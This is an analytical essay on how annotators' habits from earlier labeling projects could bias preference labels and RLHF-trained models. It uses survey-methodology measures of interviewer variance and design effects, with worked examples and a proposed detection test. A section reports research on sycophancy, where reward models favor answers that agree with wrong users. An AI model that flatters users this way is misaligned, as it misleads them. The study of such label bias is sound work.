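Interviewers can affect answers even if they don't have strong opinions, because they reword questions, skip some answer options, or help confused respondents in their own way. Each interviewer pushes everyone they interview in a similar direction. Interviewer variance is the resulting difference in answers between interviewers.

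Two interviewers can also get different answers because they talked to different kinds of people. Yu and Elliott (2024), in *Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys*, analyzed a 2021 survey in Jordan that used both face-to-face and telephone interviews. The share of male respondents had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points among the face-to-face interviewers, compared with 4 points among the telephone interviewers. Interviewers can't change a respondent's sex, so some face-to-face interviewers must have talked mostly to men and others mostly to women. If their respondents also differed in how much they trusted the government, the interviewers might not have caused the difference. *The anchoring method* (2022) calls this kind of correlation "spurious" because no answer has changed.

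The remedy is to assign respondents to interviewers at random. This is easy by telephone but hard in person, where one interviewer usually covers one neighborhood and researchers can't tell whether the answers are alike because of the interviewer or because neighbors are alike. Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, separated the two in a German survey about fear of crime. Two survey institutes each sent their own interviewer to randomly chosen addresses in the same election districts. If neighbors are alike, both interviewers should get similar answers in a district. If the interviewer matters, each one's respondents should resemble one another more than they resemble the other interviewer's. (One interviewer had to be replaced after thieves took his hubcaps and he refused to go back.)

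Labeling projects are more like telephone surveys, since software can give every rater a random share of the items.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variance in answers that is due to differences between interviewers. The University of Michigan's *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* defines it as

ρ = (variance between interviewers) / (variance between interviewers + variance within interviewers)

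ρ is 0 if it makes no difference who asks, and 1 if each interviewer gets the same answer from everyone they talk to but that answer differs between interviewers.

Even a small ρ matters when each interviewer does many interviews. Every answer then has m - 1 others from the same interviewer, where m is the number of interviews per interviewer, and it partly repeats the information in each of them. The variance of the survey's average is larger by a factor called the design effect:

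design effect = 1 + (m - 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.01 and each interviewer does 50 interviews, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.01, or 1.49. The effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by the design effect, so 1,000 interviews by 20 interviewers are worth about 670 interviews by 670 different interviewers.

### Typical values

The value of 0.01 comes from *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* (Groves and Magilavy, 1986), which pooled nine surveys. According to *Interviewer Effects in Measuring Network Size Using a Single Name Generator* (Marsden, 2001), the average ρ across 297 measures was 0.01, and a few measures reached 0.17. Groves and Magilavy pooled the surveys because most had only 30 to 40 interviewers, too few for a stable estimate from one survey. A labeling project with 40 raters would also have too few for a stable estimate.

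*The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) reports that ρ ranges from 0.001 to 0.20 and sometimes higher across surveys of all kinds, with medians typically below 0.02. ρ tends to be smaller in telephone interviews than in face-to-face ones, perhaps because supervisors can listen in more easily by telephone. Yu and Elliott give ranges from earlier research of 0.005 to 0.102 in person and 0.0018 to 0.0184 by telephone.

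The German crime survey fits the upper end of the face-to-face range. Across 118 questions, clustering made the standard errors 39 percent larger on average, which roughly halved the effective sample size. On average, interviewers accounted for 77 percent of the clustering and neighborhoods for the rest. Each interviewer did only about nine interviews, so ρ must have been fairly high. A rough calculation from these averages puts it at around 0.1 for interviewers alone.

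Interviewers seem to matter most when people are unsure how to answer. They accounted for about two thirds of the similarity in neighbors' answers about the distance to the nearest train station, even though neighbors live about equally far from it. Schnell and Kreuter had classed the question as difficult, and it offered no answer options, so respondents may have needed the interviewer's help. Answers about home ownership also clustered strongly, but almost entirely because of the neighborhood, since people know whether they own their home.

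Room for discretion has a similar effect. Marsden analyzed an American survey that asked people to name their good friends and told interviewers to ask once whether there was anyone else. The number of names had a ρ of about 0.15. When interviewers asked a separate sample only for the number of good friends, ρ was between 0.04 and 0.05. The survey did not assign respondents to interviewers at random, but the interviewers mostly worked on both samples in the same areas, so differences between respondents probably don't explain the gap.

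The evidence is less consistent on whether interviewers affect opinion questions more than factual ones. Groves and Magilavy found little difference. The DHS Program's *Modeling Interviewer Effects in DHS Surveys* examined 116 questions in 24 countries, mostly in Africa and Asia, and found a higher median ρ for subjective questions in every country. The difference remained significant in 22 countries after adjustment for other question features. If labels follow the DHS pattern, judgments about helpfulness or harm should depend more on the rater than checking whether an answer contains a phone number does.

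In newer research, Yu and Elliott compared interviewer variance between face-to-face and telephone interviews on 12 measures in Jordan and 18 in the United States. They found a significant difference on only four of the 30. But the study had just 31 face-to-face and 13 telephone interviewers in Jordan, so it could easily have missed real differences.

Dillon, Karlan and Udry (2026), in *Bounding Interviewer Effects*, used a different approach. In nine household surveys, mostly in Africa, different interviewers returned to a random sample of households and repeated some questions whose answers should not have changed. The researchers used the mismatches to estimate the share of variance in recorded answers that reflected real differences between households. This share ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, depending on the survey and the question. It was 18 percent lower by telephone than in person, while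 the older figures on interviewer variance would suggest the reverse. The share and interviewer variance aren't equivalent measures, because a household can also give a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the interviewer.

### From 50 interviews to 2,000 labels

Interviewers typically do a few dozen interviews per survey, while a rater can label thousands of items. Suppose 50 raters mark 2,000 answers each as safe or unsafe, and ρ is 0.01, as in the telephone surveys. The design effect is then 1 + 1,999 × 0.01, or about 21. The 100,000 labels therefore estimate the average rate of "unsafe" about as precisely as 4,800 labels from 4,800 different raters would.

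Even a ρ of 0.01 matters. If raters mark 30 percent of answers unsafe on average, a ρ of this size means their individual rates have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, so most raters would fall between 25 and 35 percent. An analyst who treated all 100,000 labels as independent would report a margin of error of 0.3 points, when the correct margin is 1.3.

The table shows what happens with other team sizes, still with a ρ of 0.01.

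| Raters | Labels per rater | Total labels | Design effect | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1.5 | 1,700 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 21 | 4,800 |
| 50 | 4,000 | 200,000 | 41 | 4,900 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 11 | 9,100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 2 | 50,300 |

Doubling the work of the same 50 raters barely increases the effective number of labels, which cannot exceed the number of raters divided by ρ, or 5,000 here. Spreading the same 100,000 labels over 1,000 raters makes the effective number ten times as large.

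However, the University of Michigan's guidance warns that ρ may rise if hiring more interviewers leaves less money for training or supervision. If expanding to 1,000 raters raised ρ from 0.01 to 0.05, the effective number of labels would be about 16,800, which is a third of the figure in the table but still more than three times what 50 well-trained raters provide.

### Why preferences are different

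These figures apply to an average, such as the share of answers that are unsafe. A rater's general strictness matters much less for preference labels, because it affects both answers alike and mostly cancels out.

The calculation also needs an outcome on which raters can lean one way. If software shows the two answers in random order, each rater should choose the left answer about half the time, unless they have a habit of picking one side. For that outcome, ρ would be near zero and the design effect near 1, but these values wouldn't measure the quality of the labels, because nobody trains a model to prefer answers on the left.

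A rater's taste for one kind of answer doesn't cancel out. Suppose raters pick the longer answer 60 percent of the time on average, and their individual rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then ρ is the square of 10 points divided by the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that occurs 60 percent of the time, which is 0.01/0.24, or about 0.04. With 2,000 labels from each of 50 raters, the design effect is about 84, so the 100,000 labels estimate how much people like long answers only about as precisely as 1,200 independent labels would.

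The same set of labels therefore has a separate design effect for each question an analyst uses it to answer. A reward model learns about thousands of features, including length, tone, caution and accuracy, and no single effective sample size describes how well it learns them all. The loss of effective sample size should be smallest where raters agree, such as in preferring correct arithmetic to wrong arithmetic, and largest on matters of taste.

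### Experience from other surveys

Interviewers move between surveys much as raters move between projects, so survey researchers distinguish experience gained during the current survey from experience gained before it. This prior experience is the closest survey parallel to carryover.

Most of this research measures pace. Olson and Peytchev (2007) found that interviews became shorter as a survey went on, and that experienced interviewers were faster overall, but beginners sped up more. Olson and Bilgen (2011) found that respondents were more likely to agree with statements when their interviewer was more experienced. This is closer to carryover, because a habit from earlier work may have changed what people said. But researchers can't randomly assign experience, and interviewers who stay in the job for years may have differed from the start.

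In *Adjusting to the Survey*, Pirralha, Haag and von Maurice (2023) separated practice on the current survey from earlier interviewing experience, using 8,622 telephone interviews that 180 interviewers conducted with parents in a German education panel. Interviews became shorter with practice on this survey. After adjustment for other factors, interviewers with more than five years at the survey agency were also about 7 percent faster than those with less than two. Interviewers with two to five years didn't differ significantly from the newest group, so the influence of earlier work does not seem to build up steadily.

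Interviewers may work fast because they are skilled or because they cut corners. Kosyakova, Olbrich and colleagues (2021), in *Positive Learning or Deviant Interviewing*, tried to tell these apart in a survey of refugees in Germany. For example, an interviewer in a hurry can record that a refugee never took a language course and so skip the questions about it. If interviewers had brought this habit from earlier work, those with experience on the same organization's long-running household panel should have asked fewer follow-up questions, but they didn't. Interviewers who rush through a list of similar questions or make up some of the answers might also record more uniform answers, but those with panel experience did not.

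Earlier experience did affect how interviewers adapted. Experienced interviewers and newcomers took about equally long on their first interviews, but by the fiftieth, experienced interviewers were about 14 minutes faster and newcomers about 30 minutes faster. Perhaps the experienced interviewers had settled routines and less left to learn. Raters with settled routines might also be slower to adapt to new guidelines, though getting faster at a questionnaire is quite different from learning to apply a new rule.

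Kosyakova and colleagues provide some evidence against strong carryover in surveys, but their measure of experience was crude. They knew only whether an interviewer had worked on that one panel, so someone they counted as inexperienced could have spent ten years interviewing for another company.

A bigger problem is that survey work mostly teaches compatible rules. Interviewers are supposed to read questions as written and avoid suggesting answers on every survey, so experience should usually help. Raters, however, can move between guidelines that call for opposite labels. A closer parallel would be an interviewer who was told to collect as many friends' names as possible on one survey, then joined another that allows a single follow-up. If that interviewer kept asking "Anyone else?", the new survey would count too many friends. None of these studies compared interviewers by what their earlier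 surveys had taught them.

### Influencing an answer and giving one

One reason to expect a larger ρ among raters than among interviewers is that raters give the answers themselves, so their habits affect the data directly, while interviewers only influence respondents' answers.

Interviewers control interview length much more directly than they control answers, and they accounted for 29 percent of the variance in length in the education panel, compared with about 1 percent for typical answers in telephone surveys. In the refugee survey, they accounted for about 36 percent of the variance in length but only 8 percent of the variance in how many follow-up questions came up. If ρ for safety labels were 0.1, 50 raters could provide at most 500 independent labels' worth of information about the average, however many items they labeled.

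The choice of items also affects ρ. Suppose 45 percent of answers are so harmful that every rater marks them unsafe, 45 percent are so harmless that nobody does, and 10 percent are borderline. On average, raters mark half the borderline answers unsafe, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between raters. Over the whole dataset, that standard deviation falls to 3 points, so ρ is about 0.004, compared with 0.36 on the borderline answers alone. A client who measured ρ on all the items could conclude that it hardly matters who labels them, although it matters a great deal on the borderline items, where old habits are most likely to affect the label.

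Written guidelines and training should make raters more alike. Groves and Magilavy found that changes in interviewing techniques reduced interviewer effects, so ρ isn't a fixed property of the interviewers. Clients can also have several raters label the same item, whereas a survey seldom sends several interviewers to the same person. The extra labels make the verdict on each item more reliable, but if they come from the same 50 raters, the number of raters still limits how precise the average can be.

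### Variance and a shared shift

Carryover can increase the differences between raters, or it can move all of them in the same direction. The design effect covers only the differences. For an average, the two kinds of error combine as

expected squared error = (shared shift)² + (variance / number of labels) × design effect

Suppose the correct rate of "unsafe" under a client's guidelines is 30 percent, but all 50 raters come from the same lenient project, and leftover habits lower their average to 27 percent. With 2,000 labels each and a ρ of 0.01, the typical error is about 3.07 points. If the client instead hires 1,000 raters with the same history to label 100 items each, the typical error is 3.01 points. The margin of error shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.4, so the client becomes more confident in a wrong number. A reward model trained on these labels would learn the shift as part of the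 client's standard.

Suppose each of the 50 raters is equally likely to come from a lenient project that lowers their rate by 3 points or a strict one that raises it by 3. The expected average is now correct, but the raters differ more, which raises ρ from 0.010 to about 0.014 and lowers the effective number of labels from 4,800 to 3,400. Even so, the typical error is only about 0.8 points. A client who chose between the two teams by ρ would pick the lenient team, whose average is much further off.

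Most real teams probably fall in between, with raters from a handful of earlier clients. If each earlier client shifts its raters' labels by a different amount, and these shifts have a standard deviation of 3 points, then equal groups from five clients leave an error of about 3/√5, or 1.3 points, in the average. Hiring another 500 people from the same five clients wouldn't reduce this error, but drawing raters from more clients would.

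Dillon and colleagues examined household surveys with errors that a larger sample may not remove. If interviewers' mistakes were only random noise, the first and second interviews should agree on average. But in the face-to-face surveys, the first interviews recorded households as about half a person larger than the second interviews did in Mali, and about half a person smaller in the Philippines. The researchers formally rejected the hypothesis that interviewers add only random noise.

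Part of that test treats the second interview as the truth, so mistakes in the second interview could produce some of the same pattern. Those mistakes don't as easily explain why the average difference from the second interview varied between interviewers. Dillon and colleagues recommend better questionnaires, recruitment and training, since more interviews won't correct this kind of interviewer error.

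A labeling client could likewise have a second team relabel a random sample of items. But if the second team came from the same lenient project as the first, it would also report about 27 percent, and the two teams' agreement would look like confirmation.

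## How large the effect on a trained model could be

Nobody has measured how much carryover changes a trained model, so any figure has to be calculated from assumed inputs. Under fairly moderate assumptions, carryover changes about 3 labels in 100 on a question where two clients' guidelines conflict. If two answers are nearly tied, training can turn this small difference in labels into a large change in what the model writes.

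### A rater with mixed standards

Suppose every answer has a score for helpfulness and a score for caution, and a project's guidelines are the weights that raters should give to each. The old project weights helpfulness at 0.8 and caution at 0.2, while the new one uses 0.4 and 0.6. On the painkiller question, the direct answer is 2 points more helpful than the cautious one and 2 points less cautious. Under the new guidelines, its overall advantage is

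0.4 × 2 - 0.6 × 2 = -0.4

so it is slightly worse. Suppose also that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater who applies the new guidelines correctly then picks the direct answer with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(0.4)), or 40 percent.

Now let c be the share of the old weights that persists after the move:

weights used = (1 - c) × new weights + c × old weights

If c is 0.25, the weight on helpfulness is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.5, and the weight on caution is also 0.5. The direct answer's advantage is zero, so the rater picks it 50 percent of the time.

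If 30 percent of the labels come from raters like this and the rest are correct, the pooled rate is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50, or 43 percent. A reward model that fits this rate exactly learns a gap of log(0.43/0.57), or -0.28, instead of the correct -0.40. Carryover moves the gap by 0.12 in favor of the direct answer.

All of these inputs are invented. The calculation also assumes that raters agree on how helpful and cautious each answer is, and that every affected rater keeps the same share of the old weights. Real guidelines cover many more qualities, and some of their rules aren't weights. Under DeepMind's rule against financial advice, for instance, a very helpful answer can't make up for a violation.

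*ABC-Align* (2026) also models a biased labeler this way. It simulates answers with 20 features and gives the biased labeler the weights w* + μv, where w* is the correct set of weights, v is the direction of the bias and μ is its strength. In the painkiller example, the bias adds 0.1 to the weight on helpfulness and subtracts 0.1 from the weight on caution, so μ is about 0.14. The simulation picks the direction at random, whereas bias from carryover should point toward the old guidelines, or away from them if raters overcorrect.

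The table varies the two most uncertain inputs. Each of the last three columns gives the pooled rate of choosing the direct answer, with the change in the learned reward gap in brackets. A negative c means raters overcorrect (a contrast effect).

| Share of old weights that persists (c) | Rate among affected raters | 10% of labels affected | 30% of labels affected | All labels affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
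| -0.25 | 31% | 39% (-0.04) | 37% (-0.12) | 31% (-0.40) |
| 0.10 | 44% | 41% (0.02) | 41% (0.05) | 44% (0.16) |
| 0.25 | 50% | 41% (0.04) | 43% (0.12) | 50% (0.40) |
| 0.50 | 60% | 42% (0.08) | 46% (0.24) | 60% (0.80) |
| 1.00 | 77% | 44% (0.15) | 51% (0.45) | 77% (1.60) |

The reward model ranks the direct answer first only when the pooled rate passes 50 percent. If half of the old weights persist, more than half of the labels must come from affected raters for that to happen. Most plausible combinations narrow the gap without changing the ranking.

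The example's change of 3 percentage points is believable because many single-session shifts in the tweet experiments were about that size.

### A shifted safety threshold

The same share c can also apply to a safety threshold. Suppose harm scores follow a normal distribution, and the new client wants raters to mark an answer unsafe if it is more than 1 standard deviation above the average. A rater who followed this rule correctly would mark 15.9 percent of answers unsafe. If the old client's threshold was 2 standard deviations and a quarter of it persists, the rater's threshold is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2, or 1.25 standard deviations. The rater marks only 10.6 percent of answers unsafe, missing a third of those the client wanted to catch.

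If 30 percent of the labels come from such raters, the pooled rate is 14.3 percent, and a client could easily attribute the difference to a milder batch of answers. But the errors all fall between 1 and 1.25 standard deviations, where 30 percent of the labels are wrong. The labels on plainly harmful and plainly harmless answers are all correct.

Carryover from a stricter client has a somewhat larger effect, because more answers lie close to the middle of the distribution. If the old client's threshold was at the average, the rater's threshold ends up at 0.75, and the rater marks 22.7 percent of answers unsafe.

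This leniency, like any change in general severity, cancels out when the rater chooses between two answers. The old project distorts preferences only if it changes how much weight the rater gives one quality over another, as in the painkiller example. Labels from the same people could therefore produce a safety filter that lets too much through and a reward model that seems fine.

This rule doesn't hold when guidelines require raters to prefer any safe answer to any unsafe one. Raters then have to apply the threshold before they compare answers, so a shifted threshold changes their preferences too.

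### From labels to the model's answers

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worked out how a shift in preference labels could pass through training. Their subject is raters under strain, but they note that the mechanism applies to any systematic shift, whatever its source. If f is the fraction of labels that raters give under shifted conditions and δ is the change in their probability of choosing an answer, the pooled probability is

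p = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the probability without the shift. In the painkiller example, f is 0.3 and δ is about 0.1, so the mean shift fδ is 0.03. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use values of 0.01 and 0.03 in their own illustrations. The design effect doesn't change this mean shift.

For a reward model that fits the pair exactly, the learned gap changes by

Δr = log(p/(1 - p)) - log(p₀/(1 - p₀))

A shift from 50 to 53 percent gives a Δr of 0.12, the same as in the painkiller example. The effect on the language model then depends on λ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from its starting point (β in the InstructGPT formula). For an ideal model that strikes the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the shift multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by

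exp(Δr/λ)

Suppose the model can give only two answers and starts out equally likely to give either. It should remain so after training, because raters who apply the guidelines correctly are evenly split. With a λ of 1, a Δr of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favored answer by 1.13, so the model gives that answer 53 percent of the time, exactly as often as the actual raters choose it. With a λ of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.3 and the model gives the favored answer 77 percent of the time, so a 3-point change in the labels produces a 27-point change in the model's answers.

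The result is very different for the painkiller question, where the correct gap is -0.40. With a λ of 0.1 and correct labels, the ideal model would give the direct answer only about 2 percent of the time. Carryover more than triples the odds, but the model would still give that answer only about 6 percent of the time. A weak penalty exaggerates every gap the reward model has learned, including the correct ones, so carryover should change a model's behavior most where the new guidelines barely favor either answer. A client may care least about those cases, since both answers are nearly acceptable.

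Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that their values are illustrative and need empirical validation. Actual training only approximates the ideal model, and the size of the shift depends on how reward varies across everything the model might write. Later rounds of training with other raters could also dilute or override the shift.

Their formulas build on a fuller analysis of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that only mixed pairs, where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can raise the average reward for agreeing. The equivalent for carryover is a pair in which only one answer names a dose. If both name a dose, the rater's choice can't make direct answers as a group score higher than cautious ones.

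The reward model won't necessarily favor the kind of answer that raters choose most often, because it averages log-odds, not percentages. Suppose raters choose the direct answer 55 percent of the time in nine mixed pairs and 10 percent of the time in a tenth. The nine pairs contribute log-odds of about 0.2 each, or 1.8 together, and the tenth contributes -2.2. The average therefore favors the cautious answers, even though raters chose the direct ones slightly more than half the time. A few pairs with very clear labels could outweigh a slight carryover on many close ones.

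Shapira and colleagues tested part of this on public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user also stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers got the higher average score.

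They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the kept answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model favored agreement, and less often on the others. So the direction of a bias in the rewards predicted the direction of the change in answers. This doesn't show that the bias came from raters, let alone from their earlier projects.

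In the idealized theory, the change is also proportional to p(1 - p), where p is the share of the model's answers that had the favored quality before this stage. That product is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 1 percent. A small extra reward for naming a dose should therefore have little effect on a model that rarely names one.

### Random errors and errors in one direction

Reward models can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. Suppose someone swaps a random share s of the labels. A rate of p becomes

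p(1 - s) + (1 - p)s

If 10 percent of preference labels are swapped at random, an answer that would have been preferred 80 percent of the time is preferred 74 percent of the time, and a tied pair stays at 50 percent. Random swaps move every other rate toward 50 percent, but they don't change which answer wins unless more than half the labels are swapped. Carryover errors can favor one answer, so they can break a tie or make the losing answer win.

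In the painkiller example, carryover moves the reward gap more than the same number of random label errors would. It changes about 3 labels in 100 and moves the gap by 0.12. Swapping 3 labels in 100 at random would move it by only 0.02, because most of the swaps would cancel out.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped between 0 and 50 percent of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs, and trained reward models on the results. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers fell by half when 16.3 percent of labels were swapped. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at 32.6 percent. The formula gives a similar figure, 22 percent, for a pair with a correct rate of 80 percent.

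The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy, or how often it ranks two answers as the raters did. Accuracy barely reflected the damage, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels swapped. The correlation between the smaller model's scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent swapped. A reward model apparently relies more on crude cues when its labels contain less information about quality.

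Wu also swapped labels selectively, which is closer to what carryover does. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the clearest preferences left most of the signal intact. The signal nearly disappeared when Wu reversed the 30 percent with the weakest preferences, where old habits should most easily change an annotator's choice.

But this experiment reversed every label in the chosen group, a far more drastic change than moderate carryover would cause. Carryover would also favor the same quality each time, whereas a reversed label might favor the longer answer in one pair and the shorter in the next. Wu's result is a reason to worry about errors on close pairs, but it can't be used to estimate how much carryover would affect a trained model.

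The original labels in this dataset are also very noisy. When Wu had 50 online participants judge pairs from it, they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time. A shift of 3 points would be very hard to detect amid that much disagreement.

Other research supports the idea that errors cluster on certain items. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and that reward models tend to memorize erroneous patterns in the labels. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance that a label flips depends on features of the item. DPO and SimPO, two common methods for training a language model directly on preference pairs, degraded rapidly as the share of flipped labels grew. A method that modeled the flips degraded much less, which suggests that developers can correct for errors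 whose pattern they can learn. To learn the pattern of carryover, they would probably need to know the raters' histories.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests reward models against "systematic shift noise", in which a label such as "much better" moves one step up or down with equal probability. Despite the name, these errors have no overall direction, so a reward model that tolerates them might still learn the full bias from carryover.

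### When the effect vanishes and when it grows

In the weights model, carryover changes the direct answer's advantage on any pair by

c × (0.4 × extra helpfulness - 0.4 × extra caution)

where 0.4 is the difference between the two projects' weights. If both clients use the same weights, this is zero however much of the old habit persists. It is also zero if one answer is better than the other by 2 points on both qualities, because the rater favors it equally under either set of weights.

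If only 5 percent of a project's pairs are like the painkiller question and the rest involve no conflict, carryover changes about 150 labels in 100,000, which barely lowers the average quality of the data. But a reward model flexible enough to learn how raters judge questions about medicines will still learn a gap that is off by 0.12 on those questions, which may be the ones the client wrote the new guidelines for.

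Carryover from projects with opposite priorities nearly cancels out across a team. Suppose half the team comes from the helpfulness project, half comes from a project that weighted only caution, and every annotator retains a quarter of the old weights. The helpfulness half chooses the direct answer 50 percent of the time and the caution half 31 percent, so the team as a whole chooses it 40.5 percent of the time, almost exactly the correct rate.

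The worst case is a whole team moving from one project to the next. If all the raters come from the helpfulness project, the pooled rate is 50 percent and the reward model scores the two answers equally. With a λ of 0.1, the ideal model would then give the direct answer half the time, compared with 6 percent of the time when 30 percent of the labels are affected and about 2 percent when the labels are correct. The share of raters with the same history can therefore affect the model far more than the modest differences in the labels suggest.

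### How far training still depends on human preferences

Much of current training doesn't use human preferences. For code and mathematics, developers can reward a model when its program passes the tests or its answer is correct. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on such verifiable rewards its primary stage. Training on software engineering tasks follows, and RLHF comes last to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. Carryover would be more likely to affect the tone, length and caution of such a model's responses than its arithmetic.

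*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of feedback where no such check exists. Rubrics that people write are also open to carryover.

The same preference data can also reach several models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model on the human preference dataset HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and some of the votes in a 140,000-vote collection from the chatbot comparison site Arena. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture, so any carryover in HelpSteer3 could have influenced both models. The same concern does not apply in the same way to the Arena votes, which come from members of the public who were not following a client's guidelines.

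These newer reward models write out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. They don't simply fit the Bradley-Terry formula, so the conversion from percentages to rewards is only a rough guide for them. Developers also adjust rewards by hand. *Rufus-Air* subtracts a penalty for length, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* adds a bonus for concise answers of good quality. Such corrections could offset a leftover preference for long answers, but they could not offset a leftover preference for directness about medicines.

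The largest developers disclose much less. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It doesn't say whether the same people do all three. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from its own earlier models and data that OpenAI and its vendors create, but gives no figure for human preference labels.

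AI judges could reduce the influence of raters' histories or pass it on. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a judge model's own leanings can affect its labels, so a shift that began with human raters could spread to models whose training data no human rater labeled.

Outsiders can't replace the invented inputs with real ones. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Even with a complete set of labels, outsiders would need the raters' work histories to estimate f and c.

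## How carryover could be detected

A data vendor could look for carryover in labels it already has by comparing raters who came from a particular earlier project with raters who didn't, and checking whether the two groups give different labels to items on which the projects' guidelines conflict. A randomized trial with fewer than 200 raters would give a clearer answer.

### What the records must contain

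For each label, an analyst needs to know who gave it, when, under which version of the guidelines, and which projects that rater had worked on before. The analyst can use the dates to check whether differences between raters fade over time. If a client changed a rule during the project, the guideline version helps distinguish raters who missed the change from those following another client's rule. The analyst also needs someone who has read both projects' guidelines to identify the items on which they conflict.

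Four well-known public datasets seem to offer at most the first two of these. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people in 38 countries filled in a survey, and most then talked to chatbots and rated the replies. The dataset gives each person a pseudonym and the time they finished the survey. The survey asked how well they knew chatbots and what they used them for, but not whether they had ever labeled data for an AI company. Outsiders also can't look up what else these people did on Prolific, the platform that recruited them, because of the pseudonyms.

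In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Since everyone saw every conversation, a rater can't look strict just because they were given worse ones. The dataset's field list in TensorFlow, a Google software library, includes the time of each rating and how long it took. An analyst could use these data to study how strict raters are, but not whether earlier projects made them so, because the data include no work histories.

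Analysts can also follow one person across items in PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset of harm ratings. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare individual raters' scores on similar prompts. It is less clear whether this is possible with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which NVIDIA used to train some of its reward models. In its description of the dataset, NVIDIA reports 40,476 samples with preferences from up to three raters each but doesn't mention rater IDs or dates.

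HelpSteer3 includes a short written reason for each preference, which could help detect carryover. If a rater rejects an answer because "it must tell the user to see a doctor" and the current guidelines contain no such rule, the rater may have brought the rule from another project, or may simply believe it.

Better reporting would help detect carryover, but current standards don't go far enough. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check what 1,603 papers on language technology reported about 2,667 annotation tasks. Researchers had released the guidelines for only 34.1 percent of the tasks and reported on raters' training for only 18.7 percent. The paper's recommendations for what to report include raters' training, expertise and pay, but don't mention their earlier projects.

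Vendors are therefore in the best position to run the analysis. A vendor could have one employee compare the guidelines and give the analyst only codes showing whether they conflict or agree on each item and whether each rater worked on the earlier project. The vendor should also keep the labels that clients reject, because carryover should be strongest in the early batches of a contract, and according to Lambert, developers expect to throw out a larger share of those batches over quality problems.

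### A test on conflict items

Suppose project A favored direct answers about medicines, and project B, which came later, favors cautious ones. The test has five steps:

1. Someone who knows both sets of guidelines, but hasn't seen the labels, sorts project B's items into conflict items and agreement items. Questions about medicines are conflict items. Questions about home repairs might be agreement items, if both projects prefer direct answers there.
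2. The analyst divides project B's raters into those who worked on project A and those who didn't.
3. For the conflict items, the analyst calculates how often each group chose the direct answer.
4. The analyst does the same for the agreement items.
5. The analyst repeats the comparison for each week after the raters joined project B.

With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Items | Raters from project A | Other raters | Gap |
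|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 47% | 40% | 7 points |
| Agreement | 62% | 60% | 2 points |

The raters from project A chose the direct answer slightly more often even where the guidelines agree, so they may just like direct answers a little more than other people do. That taste should also affect their choices on the conflict items, so the estimate of carryover leaves it out:

(47 - 40) - (62 - 60) = 5 points

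Economists call this a difference in differences. If each group had 100 raters who labeled 100 items of each kind, the margin of error would be about 2.4 points. This assumes that the difference between a rater's two rates has a standard deviation of 5 points across raters, in addition to chance variation. The comparison would probably detect a true effect of 5 points but could easily miss one of 2 points.

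The agreement items have to be as hard to decide as the conflict items. A taste for directness that raises a rater's chance of choosing the more direct response from 40 to 47 percent on a close pair would raise it only from 95 to about 96 percent on an easy one. If all the agreement items were easy, this ordinary taste would seem to affect only the conflict items, and the analyst would mistake it for carryover. Comparing log-odds instead of percentages helps, but using close pairs is better.

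Researchers can also check whether the difference shrinks over time. If it comes from habits from an earlier project, it should shrink as raters practice the new rules, perhaps from 5 points in the first week to 1 point in the fourth. A difference that comes from raters' lifelong tastes should stay the same.

The direction of raters' errors can also help detect carryover. Raters who keep following project A's rules would probably choose too many direct answers, while raters from a project even more cautious than B would probably choose too few. Raters might also overcorrect, which would reverse the error, so the analyst should write down the expected direction before looking at the labels.

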